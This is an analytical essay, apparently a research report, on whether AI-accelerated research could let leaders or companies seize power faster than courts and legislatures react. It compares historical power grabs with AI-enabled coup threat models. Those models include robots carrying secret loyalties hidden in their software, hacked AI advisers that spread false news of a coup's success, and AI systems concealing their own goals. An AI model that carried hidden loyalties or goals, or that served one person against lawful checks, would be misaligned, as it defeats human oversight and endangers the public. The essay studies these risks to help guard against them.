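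The exact figure warrants caution. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, as Ben Lorica noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The tests mostly have clear right answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the parts they cannot see.

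Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Progress comes from both more training compute and better methods, so if only the methods are speeding up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Because experiments limit how fast researchers can work, labour must speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

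The calculation also implies that making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on how quickly the next models increase that speed-up. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a year. That extrapolation relies on only one year of data from one company, though METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

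Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This supports the claim that a company can make large gains without a matching increase in hardware, and it is a problem for laws that identify dangerous models by their training compute. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so his evidence does not show that progress would continue at the same rate if the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

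Some of what counts as algorithmic progress comes from better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models with the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment was too small to establish whether large models behave the same way. If they do, AI would have to get good at finding and producing data, as well as at designing models, to keep a software loop going.

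Forecasters have mostly expected too little. The writer Benjamin Todd compared eighteen months of predictions with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). These are some of them:

| What people predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When AI would solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standing (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
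| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
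| Large effects on economic output and employment by now (most forecasters) | No | No |

Company leaders were the main exception, and even they were only slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, has also held up better than many readers expected. Two of its writers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Past underestimates are a reason to take the faster forecasts more seriously, but the largest were in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer.

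### How much outsiders can see

Mowshowitz points out that results from unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. Anthropic's public models alone could have supported that conclusion. Even Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected less progress, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

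Detection can take months even when a company cooperates. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had given METR a level of access that no law required. The review still came out on 5 November, almost four months after the July date, which is longer than it can take a newly elected president to take office.

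Anthropic says that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. But during METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between safety and new capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measurement is also getting harder as the models improve.

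### From capability to control

A company can double the pace of its research without gaining any control over a police force or a ballot count. The last row of Todd's table shows a similar gap, with AI surpassing most forecasts in mathematics while employment and economic output barely moved. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it to change the world. To control a state, someone has to put AI systems to work in its agencies and either get officials, soldiers and citizens to accept the systems' decisions or make that acceptance unnecessary.

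Suppose a consolidation of power takes 120 days: 30 to plan it and 90 to install obedient AI systems across the government. If better AI makes the planning ten times faster, the process still takes 93 days, and institutions that need 75 days to respond can stop it. But if the agencies already run on AI systems that one person can reprogramme, installation might take only a few days, and the same institutions would respond more than two months too late.

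## How have past power grabs fared against institutional checks?

Consolidations of power have taken anywhere from one night to several years without AI. Adolf Hitler obtained a law that let him govern without parliament 52 days after becoming chancellor, so institutions that took 75 days to respond would have been too late in 1933. South Korea's president tried to rule by martial law in 2024, but his attempt failed in about six hours.

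### Germany, 1933

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. The cabinet had only two other Nazis, and its conservative ministers expected to control Hitler. Hindenburg dissolved parliament two days later and called an election for 5 March, so for five weeks there was no parliament to vote the new government out.

Hitler's government used the weeks before the March 1933 election to suppress its opponents. A decree of 4 February allowed it to ban newspapers and meetings. Hermann Göring, who controlled the police of Prussia, the largest state, enlisted about 50,000 men as auxiliary police, mostly from Nazi and allied paramilitary groups. On 27 February an arsonist set fire to the parliament building. The next day President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended freedom of speech and let the police hold people without trial. The police then arrested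 thousands of Communists.

The Nazis still won only 44% of the vote. Hitler wanted an Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. Passing it required a two-thirds majority in parliament. The government kept out all 81 Communist deputies, and parliament changed its rules so that absent members could count as present. The Catholic Centre Party agreed to vote yes after Hitler promised it written guarantees, which never arrived. On 23 March, with stormtroopers in the hall, deputies passed the act by 444 votes to 94. Only the Social Democrats voted against it.

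A slow court had helped make Hitler's consolidation of power easier. In July 1932 Franz von Papen, then chancellor, removed Prussia's elected government. Prussia sued, and the constitutional court took 97 days to rule. It found part of the takeover unlawful but left the national government in control of the Prussian police, which Göring inherited three months later.

Slowness explains only part of the outcome. Hindenburg could have dismissed Hitler at any time in the year and a half before his own death in August 1934, but chose not to. The army would probably have obeyed him, and the dismissal could have reversed the consolidation almost at once.

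### Peru, 1992

In a self-coup, an elected leader shuts down the other branches of government. Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990, but his party held a minority of seats in Congress. On the night of 5 April 1992, he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. Soldiers occupied the Congress and court buildings, and the heads of the armed forces publicly backed him the same night. After years of guerrilla war and economic collapse, about 80% of Peruvians approved, according to polls.

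Members of Congress met in private and declared that Fujimori was no longer president. On 21 April they swore in his vice-president, Máximo San Román, in his place. They had responded in just over two weeks, which is fast for a legislature, but no soldier or ministry took orders from San Román.

Foreign governments had more influence. The United States suspended most of its aid, and in May Fujimori promised the Organization of American States an election for a new assembly. He held it in November on terms he had set, and his supporters won a majority. The constitution they wrote let him run again, and he stayed in power until a bribery scandal ended his government in November 2000.

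### South Korea, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol began much as Fujimori had, by making a late-night broadcast and sending soldiers to the legislature. He declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and his military commander then banned all political activity, including the work of the National Assembly.

Under South Korea's constitution, the National Assembly can demand an end to martial law by a vote of more than half its members, and the president must then comply. When President Yoon declared martial law, the members could hold that vote without a court, a committee or his signature, but 151 of them had to be inside the chamber.

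Police had blocked the gates by about 11 p.m. The speaker and the opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, climbed over fences to get in. Lee livestreamed his journey and asked citizens to come and help. Staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. At 1:02 a.m. all 190 members present voted to lift martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. The troops began to leave nine minutes later, and the cabinet formally ended martial law at 4:30 a.m.

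The chamber had stayed open because officials hesitated. The command controlling airspace over central Seoul delayed the special forces' helicopters for 43 minutes because nobody would tell it what the flights were for. The first soldiers reached the main building shortly before midnight, about an hour before the vote. The special forces' commander, Kwak Jong-geun, testified that he had kept live ammunition from individual soldiers and had refused an order to drag the members out. The deputy head of the intelligence service refused to help arrest politicians. Some soldiers sent to seize election offices stopped on the way at rest areas or to eat noodles.

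Much of this account comes from people who were facing investigation and had good reason to describe themselves as reluctant. But the helicopter delay and the vote are documented, and the vote came in time by no more than the length of the delay. Yoon also had not told most of the troops what their mission was. This made the plan harder to detect, but it left him relying on soldiers nobody had persuaded to take part.

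The rest of the response was slower. The first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December, when most of his party boycotted the vote. The second succeeded a week later and automatically suspended him from office, so he did not command the army while the Constitutional Court considered his case. The court removed him on 4 April 2025, 122 days after the declaration. An impeached US president, by contrast, keeps all the powers of the office during the trial.

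Yoon's guards turned away officers who came to arrest him on 3 January, and police arrested him on a second attempt on 15 January. In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence imposed partly for this resistance (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). By then, Yoon had also appealed against a life sentence for rebellion.

### Hungary after 2010

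Hungary is the best-known recent example of democratic backsliding, in which an elected leader removes checks step by step from within the political system. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won 53% of the vote in April 2010 and, because of the electoral system, 68% of the seats. A two-thirds majority was enough to change the constitution, so Orbán could lawfully remove checks on his power, which Fujimori had needed soldiers to do.

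In October 2010 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax. Within a month parliament had barred the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws. It later enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the new seats. In April 2011 it passed a new constitution, five weeks after members had introduced the text, and this took effect in January 2012. A new electoral law also favoured the largest party. In 2014 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats again, this time with 45% of the vote.

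Most of the important legal changes in Hungary's backsliding came in the first twenty months, although people usually describe the process as slow. The outside response took much longer. The government forced out more than 200 judges, many in senior posts, by cutting the judicial retirement age from 70 to 62. The European Court of Justice ruled in November 2012 that the change was unlawful, but the government had already replaced many of the judges, and few got their old positions back. The European Parliament did not begin the procedure for sanctioning Hungary until 2018, and the EU first froze large sums of money in 2022.

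Voters removed Orbán in April 2026, after sixteen years in power. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority, which allowed it to change the constitution as Fidesz had done. A narrow victory would have left much of Orbán's system in place. Orbán's consolidation of power was therefore still reversible, although by 2014 it would have been hard to tell whether it was.

### What larger datasets add

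Four countries are too few to show how often power grabs succeed. Much better figures exist for military coups. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. They called a coup successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days, a threshold that suits events this fast. The Spanish officers who took parliament hostage on the evening of 23 February 1981 surrendered by midday the next day. The Soviet hardliners who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 lasted three days.

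A coup can be decided before courts or elections can respond. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), argued that each officer tries to join the side he expects other officers to join. Plotters therefore rush to the radio station and announce that they have already won. This would explain why they can succeed with so few troops. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that a few battalions have been enough where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Singh's argument also fits events in Seoul, where officers all learned from a televised vote, at the same moment, that Yoon was losing.

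The main source on democratic backsliding is the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, which asks experts to rate every country for each year. V-Dem stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy in its March 2020 report, almost ten years after Orbán took office. Because the ratings are annual, they cannot show whether a collapse took 52 days or eleven months.

Two analyses of this data measure recovery differently. *How Democracies Prevail* (Boese et al., 2021) found that only about one in five democracies avoids breaking down once it begins to decline. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Nord et al., 2025) found that 52% of all declines since 1900 turned into recoveries, and 73% of those in the last thirty years, but it also counts countries that recovered after democracy had broken down and autocracies that became harsher and then relented. Together, the results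 suggest that checks often fail to stop a decline and that many countries recover anyway. The recoveries are encouraging only if the people in power still depend on others who can turn against them.

### The deportation flights of March 2025

Two disputes from the second Trump administration show a race between officials and judges in much more detail. Neither put the government beyond the reach of courts or voters.

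In March 2025 the administration invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to deport Venezuelans it accused of belonging to a gang. Officials had been moving detainees to a centre in south Texas since early March. President Trump signed the proclamation on Friday 14 March, but the White House did not publish it, and lawyers who suspected what was coming sued overnight. Judge James Boasberg later set out Saturday's events in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025):

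| Time on 15 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:12 a.m. | Five detainees sue |
| 9:40 a.m. | Boasberg forbids the government to deport the five |
| 3:53 p.m. | The White House publishes the proclamation |
| 5:00 p.m. | A hearing begins on whether to protect everyone else |
| 5:22 p.m. | Boasberg pauses it so that the government's lawyer can ask about flights |
| About 5:25 and 5:45 p.m. | Two planes take off from Texas |
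| About 6:45 p.m. | Boasberg orders the government to bring back anyone in the air |
| 7:25 p.m. | He issues a written order |
| 7:37 and 8:10 p.m. | The planes land in Honduras |
| After midnight | They reach El Salvador, where most of the passengers go to prison |

The first plane left 92 minutes after the proclamation became public. Judge Boasberg protected the whole group less than three hours after publication, which is very fast for a court, even though the government's lawyer spent part of that time saying he had no details to give. Officials could also act quickly when they chose to obey, and guards took several of the five men off the planes after the 9:40 order.

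The government argued that Judge Boasberg's spoken words were not an injunction, that the planes had left US airspace before he spoke, and that the men had sued in the wrong court. It won on the last point. In *Trump v. J. G. G.*, decided on 7 April 2025, five U.S. Supreme Court justices cancelled Boasberg's orders and held that detainees must file habeas petitions, which challenge the legality of detention, in the district where they are held. But the Court also required the government to notify detainees early enough for them to go to a judge before being deported.

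This requirement made the government wait for the courts, which had become little faster since March. On 18 April agents tried to fly another group out of Texas after giving them about a day's notice. Lawyers used that day to reach the Supreme Court, which halted the removals overnight, before agents had completed them, as NOTUS reported. On 16 May the justices ruled that roughly 24 hours' notice was too little, according to Courthouse News, and judges in Colorado and Pennsylvania required three weeks.

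Much less could still be undone for the people on the March flights. The government had sent 137 of them under the Alien Enemies Act, and they spent four months in a Salvadoran prison before a prisoner exchange returned them to Venezuela. In February 2026, Boasberg ordered the government to help those who had since left Venezuela for other countries return to the United States and contest their cases.

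Punishing the officials has been slower still. Boasberg found probable cause for criminal contempt in April 2025, but appeals judges twice blocked him. On 29 September 2026, more than eighteen months after the flights, the full appeals court was still hearing arguments over whether he could investigate who was responsible (Associated Press, *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe*, 2026).

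### The dismantling of USAID

The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which a 1998 law had made a separate agency, had more than 10,000 staff when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day he ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid, and four days later the State Department told most aid groups to stop work. A cost-cutting team under the businessman Elon Musk gained access to the agency's computer systems, and security officials who resisted the team were put on leave. By 3 February the headquarters was closed to staff.

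The government argued that the president has broad authority over foreign affairs and that Musk was only an adviser. It also argued that employees should take their complaints to personnel boards, and aid groups should take theirs to a court for contract claims. This last argument was effective because it split the challenges among several forums, none of which could rule on the agency as a whole.

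Judges responded within days. On 7 February Carl Nichols stopped the government from putting about 2,200 employees on leave, but two weeks later he lifted the order, partly because the employees' complaints probably had to go to the personnel boards instead. On 13 February Amir Ali ordered the government to restore funding. Officials replied that they could still cancel contracts one by one, and by 26 February they had decided to end about 5,800 awards, more than 90% of the agency's total. On 5 March the Supreme Court refused to block an order to pay for work that aid groups had already done.

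On 18 March a third judge, Theodore Chuang, found that Musk's team had probably violated the Constitution. He ordered it to restore employees' access to email and other systems, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later. The State Department took over what was left of the agency's programmes on 1 July.

In July, Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid at Trump's request rather than insist on the spending it had approved. In late August the White House asked it to cancel nearly $5 billion more, so late that the authority to spend the money would expire before Congress had to answer. Judge Ali ordered the government to spend it. On 26 September, four days before that authority expired, the Supreme Court let the administration keep $4 billion frozen, which meant the money could lapse without a vote in Congress.

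Some of the damage was reversible, since the government could still pay old bills and a later Congress could re-create the agency. But the staff had scattered, clinics had closed, and patients had missed months of treatment that they could not make up.

### What decided each race

| Case | Speed | Visibility | Who could reverse it | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 52 days to the Enabling Act | Public | Hindenburg, who declined | Police and ministries obeyed |
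| Peru | One night | Public after the broadcast | Congress, on paper | The army backed Fujimori |
| South Korea | Over in 6 hours | Public after the broadcast | The Assembly, by one vote | Several refused or stalled |
| Hungary | About 20 months to a new constitution | Public, in many steps | Voters, with a large enough majority | They applied the new laws |
| March flights | 92 minutes from publication to take-off | Secret until the last hours | Courts, before the planes left | They completed the flights |
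| April removals | About a day's notice | Detainees and lawyers knew | The Supreme Court | They stopped when ordered |
| USAID | About 5 weeks to end most awards | Public | Courts in part; Congress declined | Some resisted and lost access |

Defenders had a chance to respond when a power grab was public, but most of the successful ones were public too. Secrecy mattered most in March 2025, when a few hours' warning would have been enough. Institutions with the power to reverse an action were most effective when they could use it alone and wanted to, as in Seoul. Hindenburg and Congress had comparable powers but did not use them, so faster procedures would not have helped.

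The effect of officials' cooperation is harder to separate from the effect of a leader's popularity. Most of the public supported Fujimori, while Yoon's approval rating had fallen as low as 17%, and soldiers may be more willing to stall when the president is unpopular. Still, obstruction inside the government gave the Assembly time that no legal procedure could have provided. Obstruction at USAID gained almost no time, because a small team that controlled the computer systems could lock out the people who objected.

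## Which steps in seizing power could AI shorten?

Seizing power requires winning over other people, working out a plan and sometimes building something, such as an armed force. AI could make persuasion and planning much faster. Building is harder to speed up and harder to hide, so the more of it a plan requires, the more time institutions will probably have to respond.

Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden compared several routes to power in their Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups*. In such a coup, a small group seizes power by relying on advanced AI in place of human supporters. The three authors assumed AI systems that outperform the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, and robots good enough to replace soldiers. They thought such a system could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day.

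### Taking over from inside the government

A head of state who removes checks step by step starts with lawful authority and a large staff, and the staff cause much of the delay. Officials can read an order narrowly, take months over it, refuse it or tell a reporter. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work at the Justice Department, quotes Harry Truman's prediction of how General Eisenhower would fare as president: "'Do this! Do that!' And nothing will happen." Rozenshtein thinks the difficulty of getting orders carried out has limited presidents more than the Constitution has.

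The Forethought report considers what would happen if a president replaced the officials with AI systems that did as the president asked. Rozenshtein describes a system that could instead supervise the officials while they stayed in their jobs. Its developers would train it on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts to predict what the president would want, even on subjects the president had never considered, such as wetland permits. It would then check every memo against its predictions. In 2025 Musk's cost-cutting team used an AI model from Meta to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them a way to resign. Rozenshtein points out that a similar model could assess employees' loyalty.

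In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, instead expects AI to concentrate power at the top. DiNapoli imagines a single AI adviser in the Oval Office that draws on information from across the government and suggests decisions to the president. Few laws would restrict it, because most limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not bind the president. The adviser would shorten planning, but people would still have to carry out the decisions and could stall. Rozenshtein's version would speed up a consolidation of power more, because it acts on the slowest step, which is carrying out decisions.

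Planning also takes time, because someone has to decide which judges to replace, which opponents to prosecute and which laws have useful loopholes. The Forethought report predicts that AI will help with all of this, but Davidson was less certain in an August 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He thought developers would find it harder to train AI in political strategy than in coding, because a computer can quickly check whether a program works, while a political plan plays out slowly in a complicated society. He was more impressed by the evidence on persuasion. In one experiment, as he remembered it, AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum did about as well as the top few per cent of human users.

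AI can't bring forward an election or make judges reach retirement age sooner. Orbán's two-thirds majority let him get around such delays by changing the rules. A leader without such a majority would have to wait for the next election or break the law openly.

### Commanding an automated army

Plotters in an ordinary coup spend much of their time finding out which officers will join them. In mature democracies they rarely get far, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. If robots took orders from one person, that person could skip the search for willing officers. Replacing only part of the army with such robots could be enough. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if 10% of the forces were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a confusing constitutional crisis.

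A head of state could get control of military robots openly, by arguing that they should obey the commander-in-chief. The Forethought report describes a scenario in which developers train military AI to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Davidson thought US law as written might permit robots that simply obey the president, though he believed this would go against the intention of the Constitution. A company would have to hide its control, and could do so by building in a secret loyalty, so that the robots appear to serve the army until the chief executive tells them otherwise. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could also take over many robots at once, especially if hurried designers had reused the same software in all of them.

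An army of robots would take years to design, build and deploy, but the state would do that work publicly, to defend the country. Someone plotting to seize power wouldn't need to start until the robots were in service, and the remaining steps might then take hours.

Armed forces usually buy new technology slowly. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that this worried her more than a steady, moderate pace would have, even though it might seem to give plenty of warning, because an army that has adopted AI slowly has had little practice at vetting it, and a war or an arms race might then force it to hurry. She gave the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in a few years, as an example of how fast a military programme can move under pressure.

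AI could also speed up a coup by human soldiers. If most officers came to rely on the same AI adviser, plotters could hack it and use it to tell them all at once that the coup had already won. A trusted adviser might spread that belief faster and more convincingly than the radio announcements Singh studied. But officers could still telephone one another, and a few well-placed doubters would be enough to undermine the belief.

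### Building an army in secret

A private army is slow to build and almost impossible to hide today, because it takes many people who may reveal it. With AI, it would need far fewer people and much less research time. The Forethought report suggests that one company's AI systems could do more thinking on military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Robots could then do the manufacturing.

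They would still need factories, metal, chips and electricity. In the report's scenario, a company gets these by honest means. It automates its own workforce, earns trillions of dollars and openly builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones and uses the drones against military and political leaders.

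In this story the slow part is public but looks like ordinary business. Inspectors could count the factories, but working out what the owner meant to do with them would delay detection.

This route also depends on the largest technical advances. Davidson told AXRP that seizing power without first getting loyal AI into the government would rest on "more sci-fi-esque claims" about what superintelligent AI could do with a small amount of physical equipment. The table compares which steps take the most time in each case.

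| Route | Winning people over | Thinking and planning | Building things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backsliding by a head of state | Most of the delay: legislators, officials and voters | Legal strategy, drafting and campaigns | Very little |
| Misuse of automated forces | Little, once robots replace soldiers | Hacking, or hiding a loyalty in the software | Years, but the state does it beforehand |
| Secret build-up | Little, if robots do the work | Weapons research | Most of the delay: factories, robots, chips and power |

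### Acting before anyone can object

Presidents could act within hours long before AI, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills. But they could not get a complicated new order carried out everywhere at once. In Rozenshtein's emergency scenario, a foreign government uses AI to attack targets such as the power grid, the financial system or water treatment plants. Within hours, the president invokes emergency economic powers, the Defense Production Act and the president's own constitutional authority, and AI systems begin to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis may pass in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place and can be used in the next emergency.

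The president has finished acting before Congress can react. Secrecy hides the details, and courts usually defer to presidents on national security, though Rozenshtein acknowledges exceptions such as the steel case. Ending an emergency can be much harder than declaring one. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, and he vetoed both attempts. More than 40 national emergencies were in force when Rozenshtein gave the lecture in October 2025.

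Monitoring that outlasts an emergency does not by itself consolidate power. Bush's warrantless wiretapping outlasted the emergency that prompted it, and voters still gave the presidency to the other party in 2008. The monitoring would threaten the checks on presidential power if the president could use it against the people able to stop it, such as judges, reporters and opposition candidates.

Rozenshtein gives a second example, in which the machines act even faster. At 3:47 one morning, a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the electrical grid on the US east coast. An American system detects the probe in 30 milliseconds, classifies it as preparation for an attack and strikes back under authority that officials delegated in advance. Within three minutes it has disrupted the other country's air defences and power grids. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, the president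 hears about it over breakfast, and congressional leaders find out from CNN. No legislature could have considered this act of war in time, but the president had no part in it either. Such speed would help someone consolidate power only if that person set the rules the system follows.

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) apply the argument to everyday administration, focusing on government AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks now done by civil servants or soldiers. A court can grant interim relief only while there is still something to halt. The judge in the March 2025 deportation case had a little time to act partly because people had to drive buses and board planes. Officials took weeks to cancel USAID awards, but AI agents could perhaps do it in an afternoon, and the aid groups would have to sue afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues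 warn that remedies after the fact are harder to obtain, particularly against the federal government, and may be completely inadequate.

A few hours' delay before a court responds may do little lasting harm if a judge can order officials to undo the action, such as by reinstating a cancelled contract or unfreezing a bank account. The delay matters more when officials delete records that nobody copied or send someone to a foreign prison, because a judge can't restore the records or easily bring the person back.

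The agents could also delay detection. O'Keefe and colleagues list scandals that came to light because government insiders spoke up, including the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Engineers will have to build government AI agents to keep secrets, so by default the agents will not report wrongdoing to outsiders. Officials might therefore give them the most controversial work. An agent can also act online without revealing that it belongs to the government, so a politician whose email it hacked would not know whom to sue.

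Replacing staff with AI may matter more for secrecy than for speed, because the exposure of the Watergate and wiretapping scandals depended on insiders. But an automated agency would still need people to instruct the AI agents, maintain them and read the results. Any of those people could copy the records, as Edward Snowden did when he was a contractor with access to the NSA's computer systems. The risk of a leak would disappear only if one person could run the whole operation alone.

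### An illustrative race

Suppose, for illustration, that a consolidation of power takes 540 days without AI, a little less than Orbán's first twenty months. Suppose also that the institutions that could stop it need 30 days to detect it, 20 to decide what to do and 10 to enforce the decision, for a total response time of 60 days.

| Case | Consolidation | Response | Which finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
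| No AI | 540 days | 60 days | The check |
| AI makes every step ten times faster | 54 days | 60 days | The consolidation |
| AI cannot speed up 180 of the days | 216 days | 60 days | The check |
| The same, but secrecy raises detection to 200 days | 216 days | 230 days | The consolidation |

In the third case, AI shortens 360 days to 36 but leaves the other 180 unchanged. Even infinitely fast AI could not bring the total below 180 days. The part of a job that nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole job can go, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

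In the second case, the plotters win by only six days, so one extra week that AI could not shorten would reverse the result. A claim that AI will make a power grab ten times faster is therefore of little use until someone has identified the slowest step. In the last case, the plotters must keep their secret for more than 186 days to win. That is easier if the slowest step is routine, such as waiting for a contract to start, than if it is building a weapons factory. The company in the Forethought scenario avoids this problem because its factories have an innocent use.

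### If nobody ever seizes power

The example assumes a plan to detect and a moment when it succeeds. Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated without either. She helped write the report on coups and takes them seriously, but told 80,000 Hours that she gives more weight than Davidson does to wealth and to people's ability to understand what is happening.

In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar imagines a company called Apex that automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its computer systems. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and a rival control of 60% of the computing power for American AI, but the council's economic models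 predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035, the executives could take over the council by force but don't need to, because their systems draft most of its proposals, assess the options and filter the news that everyone else reads.

Americans would vote in three congressional elections and a presidential one during those years. In a version that Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, they would still choose among candidates, but party insiders would pick those candidates with the help of biased AI, and the candidates would compete mainly over who offers the largest state benefits. A small group would decide foreign policy and investment outside the electoral process. No one would cancel an election or send soldiers to a parliament, so a court would have no obvious unlawful act to consider. Hadshar also suggests that AI could progress too fast for election cycles to have much influence.

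Hadshar's main historical comparison is with countries that depend on oil revenue. Governments that do not need their citizens' taxes often pay little attention to their citizens. Norway is rich in oil and thoroughly democratic, and strong institutions may be what protects it. But by her rough figures, oil provides only about 30% of Norway's public revenue, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is therefore much weaker evidence that institutions would protect a country whose government got nearly all its revenue from AI companies.

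Hadshar's scenario requires no robot soldiers or secret loyalties, which makes it easier to believe than one with a drone army. But it requires many people to trust biased advice for years, including journalists, judges and politicians who would lose power. Rival companies and foreign governments would have good reasons to expose the bias. Hadshar told Qureshi that people might abandon AI advice if it were obviously bad, so she worries more about bias that is hard to notice. Six years is plenty of time for most of the checks in her scenario to work. They fail because nobody sees a reason to use them, so faster courts or legislatures would not solve the problem.

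### Would the systems obey, and would only one side have them?

All the coup scenarios depend on AI systems that do what one person wants, even when it is illegal. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson raised several doubts about whether someone could secure that obedience. An automated military would probably consist of hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, and a company might find it very hard to build hidden control into all of them. Contractors would review the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign sabotage. A secret loyalty could also be discovered years later, if someone kept a copy of the model and invented a better test.

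Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested another obstacle: a company that can train an AI to hide its loyalty has reason to fear that the AI is also hiding its own goals. Davidson was not convinced that this would stop a determined company, which might have good tests for hidden goals. But he accepted that executives who already worried about losing control of their AI would hesitate to spread it through the armed forces.

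These doubts apply mostly to companies. A head of state can openly demand loyal AI systems, so Davidson thought such an attempt was less likely to fail. He was most worried about countries such as China and Russia, where the leader has already removed most checks on their power.

The other assumption is exclusive access, meaning that a few people have much better AI than everyone else. If courts, reporters and opposition parties had equally good systems, they could plan just as quickly. The industry is concentrated. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete with each other, and each has reason to stop the others from taking over the government. Exclusive access would become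 more likely if one company pulled far ahead or if a government merged the leading projects, as in Hadshar's story.

Davidson thought it unclear whether exclusive access would be enough by itself for a coup. He was more confident that a president with loyal military robots could succeed without exclusive access, since the strategy would be obvious. Equal access would not help the president's opponents much, because even if they had an excellent AI model, they could not install it in robots that the government controls.

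Loyal systems can do this only after a government deploys them, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that governments adopt software slowly and clumsily. If a police force takes five years to automate, lawmakers have that long to decide whose orders its systems will follow. They will have far less time if they wait until a president gives an order that the systems should refuse.

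## Has AI-assisted action already run ahead of oversight?

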